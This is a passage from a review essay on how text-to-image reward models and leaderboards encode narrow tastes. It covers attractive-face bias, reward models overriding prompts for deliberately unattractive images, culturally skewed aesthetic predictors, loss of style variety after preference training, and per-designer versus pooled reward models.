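Meng and colleagues warn that if the criteria reflect a narrow or culturally uniform view of good and bad, the generator may produce less varied pictures and marginalise minority or unconventional styles. They recommend more varied criteria and training data, but their experiments don't measure the effect of narrow criteria. They could start with the 10,277 paintings they have already labelled. If Impressionist paintings get far more negative labels for edges than Baroque ones, the rubric is probably penalising a style.

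### Standards that no rubric states

Raters also apply standards that nobody wrote down. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) studied one of these, a preference for good-looking faces, in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They asked 47 people to rank the faces in 20 sets of four and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

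The most useful comparison is between the two real photographs in each set, because neither has a generator's errors. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so the fidelity instruction reduced the influence of attractiveness but did not remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so ranking a face first may have made it seem more attractive.

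The researchers used the participants' choices to simulate Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, to see how this could affect a leaderboard. When less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness rating 34) were matched against more attractive generated faces (68), the generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (64 against 54), they led by only 12 points.

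A lead of 124 points is large, more than twice the 57 points by which Ban and colleagues' best trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original in Arena's votes. But Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs for their difference in attractiveness, and a real leaderboard also includes landscapes, logos and posters. They present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not a measurement of existing ones.

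Reward models have the same preference. The researchers took 100 photographs of faces, used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 images. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models they tested. Such edits can change other things too, so they also tested HPSv3 on real photographs, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness.

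The preference can even override the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose to 0.87 after 20 steps of adjusting the starting noise to raise the score from HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. In a related test on 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

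Mannering and colleagues removed most of this bias from the scores by subtracting an amount based on predicted attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This correction only works for a bias that someone has already found. Nobody had written down the preference for attractive faces, so it was harder to object to than a written criterion against blurred edges.

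### Asking for an ugly picture

Sometimes a user wants a picture that most people would dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine this in a position paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They had a model add two to four effects, such as poor lighting or missing detail, to each of 300 ordinary image captions. The effects were based on the descriptions of bad images in the annotation guide for *VisionReward*, so descriptions of the rubric's lowest grades became instructions.

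Each generator made one image from the plain caption and one from the altered prompt. The reward models then scored both images against the altered prompt. A vision-language model decided which image really followed that prompt better, and its verdicts agreed well with people's (κ = 0.80). The table combines the results with those of Mannering and colleagues for faces:

| Model | Chose the image that followed the altered prompt | Correlation with facial attractiveness |
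|---|---|---|
| BLIP (not trained on preferences) | 96.5% | – |
| CLIP (not trained on preferences) | 91.3% | Not among its five strongest |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.52 |

BLIP and CLIP, which only measure how well an image matches a text, did best, so the prompts were not too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than random guessing. It also did badly with emotions, scoring an angry face above a happy version of the same face only 19 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for anger.

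PickScore complicates the argument because it learned from people's choices and still did about as well as GPT-5 (85.3 per cent), possibly because its raters judged images for their own prompts. Someone who has asked for a blurry picture is likely to choose the blurry one. PickScore does strongly favour attractive faces when the caption is just "a photo of a face". It seems to have a conventional taste that a prompt can often override, whereas HPSv3 tends to follow its own taste even when that conflicts with the prompt.

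Generators trained on such scores can follow prompts less closely. In about 64 per cent of cases, DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, made an image from the altered prompt that showed the requested effects no better than its ordinary image did. Its angry faces scored 0.27 for showing the right emotion, compared with 0.51 for the original FLUX, but its happy faces scored higher than the original's. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore did not follow the altered prompts significantly less often (p = 0.57), although its images became more conventionally attractive.

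Guo and colleagues also selected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. HPSv3 gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of 12 on its August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive generated images typically score between 10 and 15.

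### Error or majority taste?

Guo and colleagues concede that these results are not a technical failure, because the reward models work as designed. Whether a low score is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

Suppose a user asks for a blurry photograph of a street at night, and HPSv3 scores a sharp one higher. The score is wrong about which picture matches the prompt, but it may correctly predict which one HPSv3's annotators would choose. The study cannot settle that, because the people who checked the images judged how well each one followed the prompt, not which they liked. If a developer trains a generator on the score, the user gets a sharp photograph even if the prediction was accurate.

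The score for *The Scream* is harder to call an error, since no user asked for anything. If most people would prefer a generated picture of the same scene to the painting, the score describes their taste correctly but is not much evidence of the painting's artistic value. The comparison with the leaderboard is also weak evidence. A reward model trained on pairs learns only how images for the same prompt differ, so its scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable. The test with photographs avoids this problem because it compares two pictures under one prompt.

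Pleasing the majority is a reasonable default when the prompt leaves the style open, but it doesn't justify ignoring an explicit request. A generator can have that default and still follow such requests. Google's Nano Banana could make a conventionally attractive picture and then an unattractive one on request. Its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points between the plain and altered prompts, compared with 3.2 for FLUX and 1.1 for DanceFlux.

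### Raters from different places

The majority in a dataset is the majority of the people who happened to rate it. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the aesthetic predictor that helped to select Stable Diffusion's training images. They found that its training scores came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Researchers often treat a score of 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image, and the predictor applied to paintings gives some odd results:

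| Paintings | Number | Median score | Number scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard are known for street scenes of Paris. A developer who kept only images above the threshold would keep nearly all of their work but only one work by Picasso.

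The predictor also scored the collection of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania or the 13,054 from Islamic art reached 6.5. But Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, and Japanese artists scored well, so a preference for Western art cannot fully explain the scores. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor also gives higher scores to flat, figurative pictures than to photographs of objects such as vases.

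Choosing raters from the country shown in a picture helps, but those raters still don't all agree. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people rated generated pictures of their own cultures. For a picture of "a person in Switzerland", two French-speaking Swiss raters gave 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and a German-speaking one gave 1. *CulturalFrames* (2025) recorded annotators' reasons for their ratings, which showed that they sometimes noticed different faults in the same image or penalised the same fault differently.

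Some apparent differences in taste come from how people use a rating scale. *CuRe* (2025) describes raters who gave matching explanations but very different scores. Researchers should therefore read the explanations before they attribute a disagreement to culture, but they should also be careful about discarding the disagreement. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) tests reward models on *CulturalFrames* image pairs in which one image is marked as culturally preferred. This reduces the raters' varied judgements to a winner and a loser.

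Models that rate images also match some people's tastes more closely than others'. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared the aesthetic judgements of 19 multimodal models with those of different groups of people. When given no information about the user, 17 of the models came closer to women's preferences than to men's. In assessments of overall aesthetic quality, nearly all the models came closest to the preferences of university-educated women aged 22 to 25.

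### Fewer kinds of picture after training

If training rewards one taste, the generator may lose the ability to make other kinds of picture. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, styles, layouts or tones. They trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 with four different methods:

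| Version of FLUX | Coverage of styles | Variety of tones | Variety of layouts | Similarity of faces (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.563 | 0.280 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.389 | 0.391 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.488 | 0.348 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.580 | 0.259 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 | 0.251 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest HPSv2.1 score of the four but lost three-quarters of the original's coverage of styles. With DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces, and prompts for black-and-white pictures produced the usual colourful images.

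SRPO and the new method increased the coverage of styles with the same reward model, so the loss is not inevitable. The new method adjusts the reward to offset the reward model's known preference for glossy images. Adding CLIP to the reward also raised Flow-GRPO's coverage of styles from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the original model's. Chen and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning method, so an independent test would be useful.

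These prompts name a style, so the test shows whether a generator can still produce that style when asked. A generator may also give nearly the same picture every time for one prompt, which is a separate problem. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports surprisingly little variation between pictures from the same prompt in SDXL-Turbo and a fast version of FLUX, but does not attribute this to preference training. To show that a rubric causes repetitive pictures, researchers need to compare the same generator before and after training on the rubric.

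### One designer's labels or everyone's

Instead of looking for a standard that suits everybody, developers can train a separate model for each person. Peng and colleagues tried this with the 20 designers, who agreed on the better screen only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. They started with UIClip, a model that scores interfaces, and trained one copy on 360 comparisons by a single designer. They did this for every designer and compared the results with copies trained on pooled labels. Each model then predicted the designer's choices for 120 comparisons it had not seen:

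| Training labels | Correct winner | Correct winner and strength |
|---|---|---|
| None from this study | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| 360 from all designers | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| 7,200 from all designers | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| 360 from the designer in question | 60.2% | 34.4% |

The individual models predicted the winner better than the pooled model trained on 20 times as much data, but their lead of 2.7 points is only about three comparisons per designer. The pooled model was better at predicting whether a designer would answer "better" or "much better". Without those strengths in their training data, the individual models also lost their lead. When trained only on who won, they were right 57.2 per cent of the time, slightly less than the large pooled model.

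The results also do not show that a shared standard must do badly. The designers agreed with one another often enough that the majority's choice must match an average designer's choice in at least 64 per cent of comparisons. A program that always picked the majority's choice would therefore have beaten both models. The pooled model had not learned the designers' common taste very well, and a better one might.

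Models of individual taste may help more when tastes differ more. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) used reward models to steer a generator by repeatedly rewriting the prompt. Two general reward models, including HPSv3, led to the same oversaturated look, while a model that accounted for each user's taste led to clearly different pictures for different users.

The main drawback is that each designer spent about 90 minutes labelling 600 comparisons, which few customers would do before using a product. A quicker option is to show a general model a few of the person's past choices. GPT-5 predicted 58.9 per cent of choices when given eight of the designer's own comparisons as examples, against 57.7 per cent with none. Peng and colleagues also suggest looking for groups of designers with similar tastes, such as minimalists. A new user could then pick a group instead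 of labelling hundreds of screens.

A model of one person's taste can also copy that person's inconsistencies. Some designers changed their answers while deciding, and the study did not measure how often they would give the same answer a week later. A company that wants all its screens to look alike also has reason to prefer a shared standard, because 20 individual models would steer its generator toward different styles.

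### Where there is something to be right about

In dermatology, modelling one doctor's preferences would usually be a bad idea. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a picture shows vitiligo, at least one of them is wrong, and a model trained on that doctor's labels would learn the mistake. Dermatologists can use clinical descriptions and confirmed diagnoses to settle the disagreement, whereas two painters arguing about colour have no equivalent.

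A shared medical standard can still favour one group. A checklist that described psoriasis only as pink or red would reject correct pictures of psoriasis on dark skin. Unlike the bias against unconventional paintings, this would be a factual error, and the remedy is to correct the checklist for everyone. The dermatologist who worked with Wang and colleagues did this by including how psoriasis looks on both light and dark skin.

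In interface design, researchers can test whether people can read the text on a screen or find the payment button, so a designer who likes pale grey text on white can be wrong about its legibility. Whether a banking app looks more trustworthy in light or dark colours depends more on the viewer. A developer could use one checklist for legibility and working buttons in every project, and let each client decide how much weight to give calmness, decoration and dark colours.
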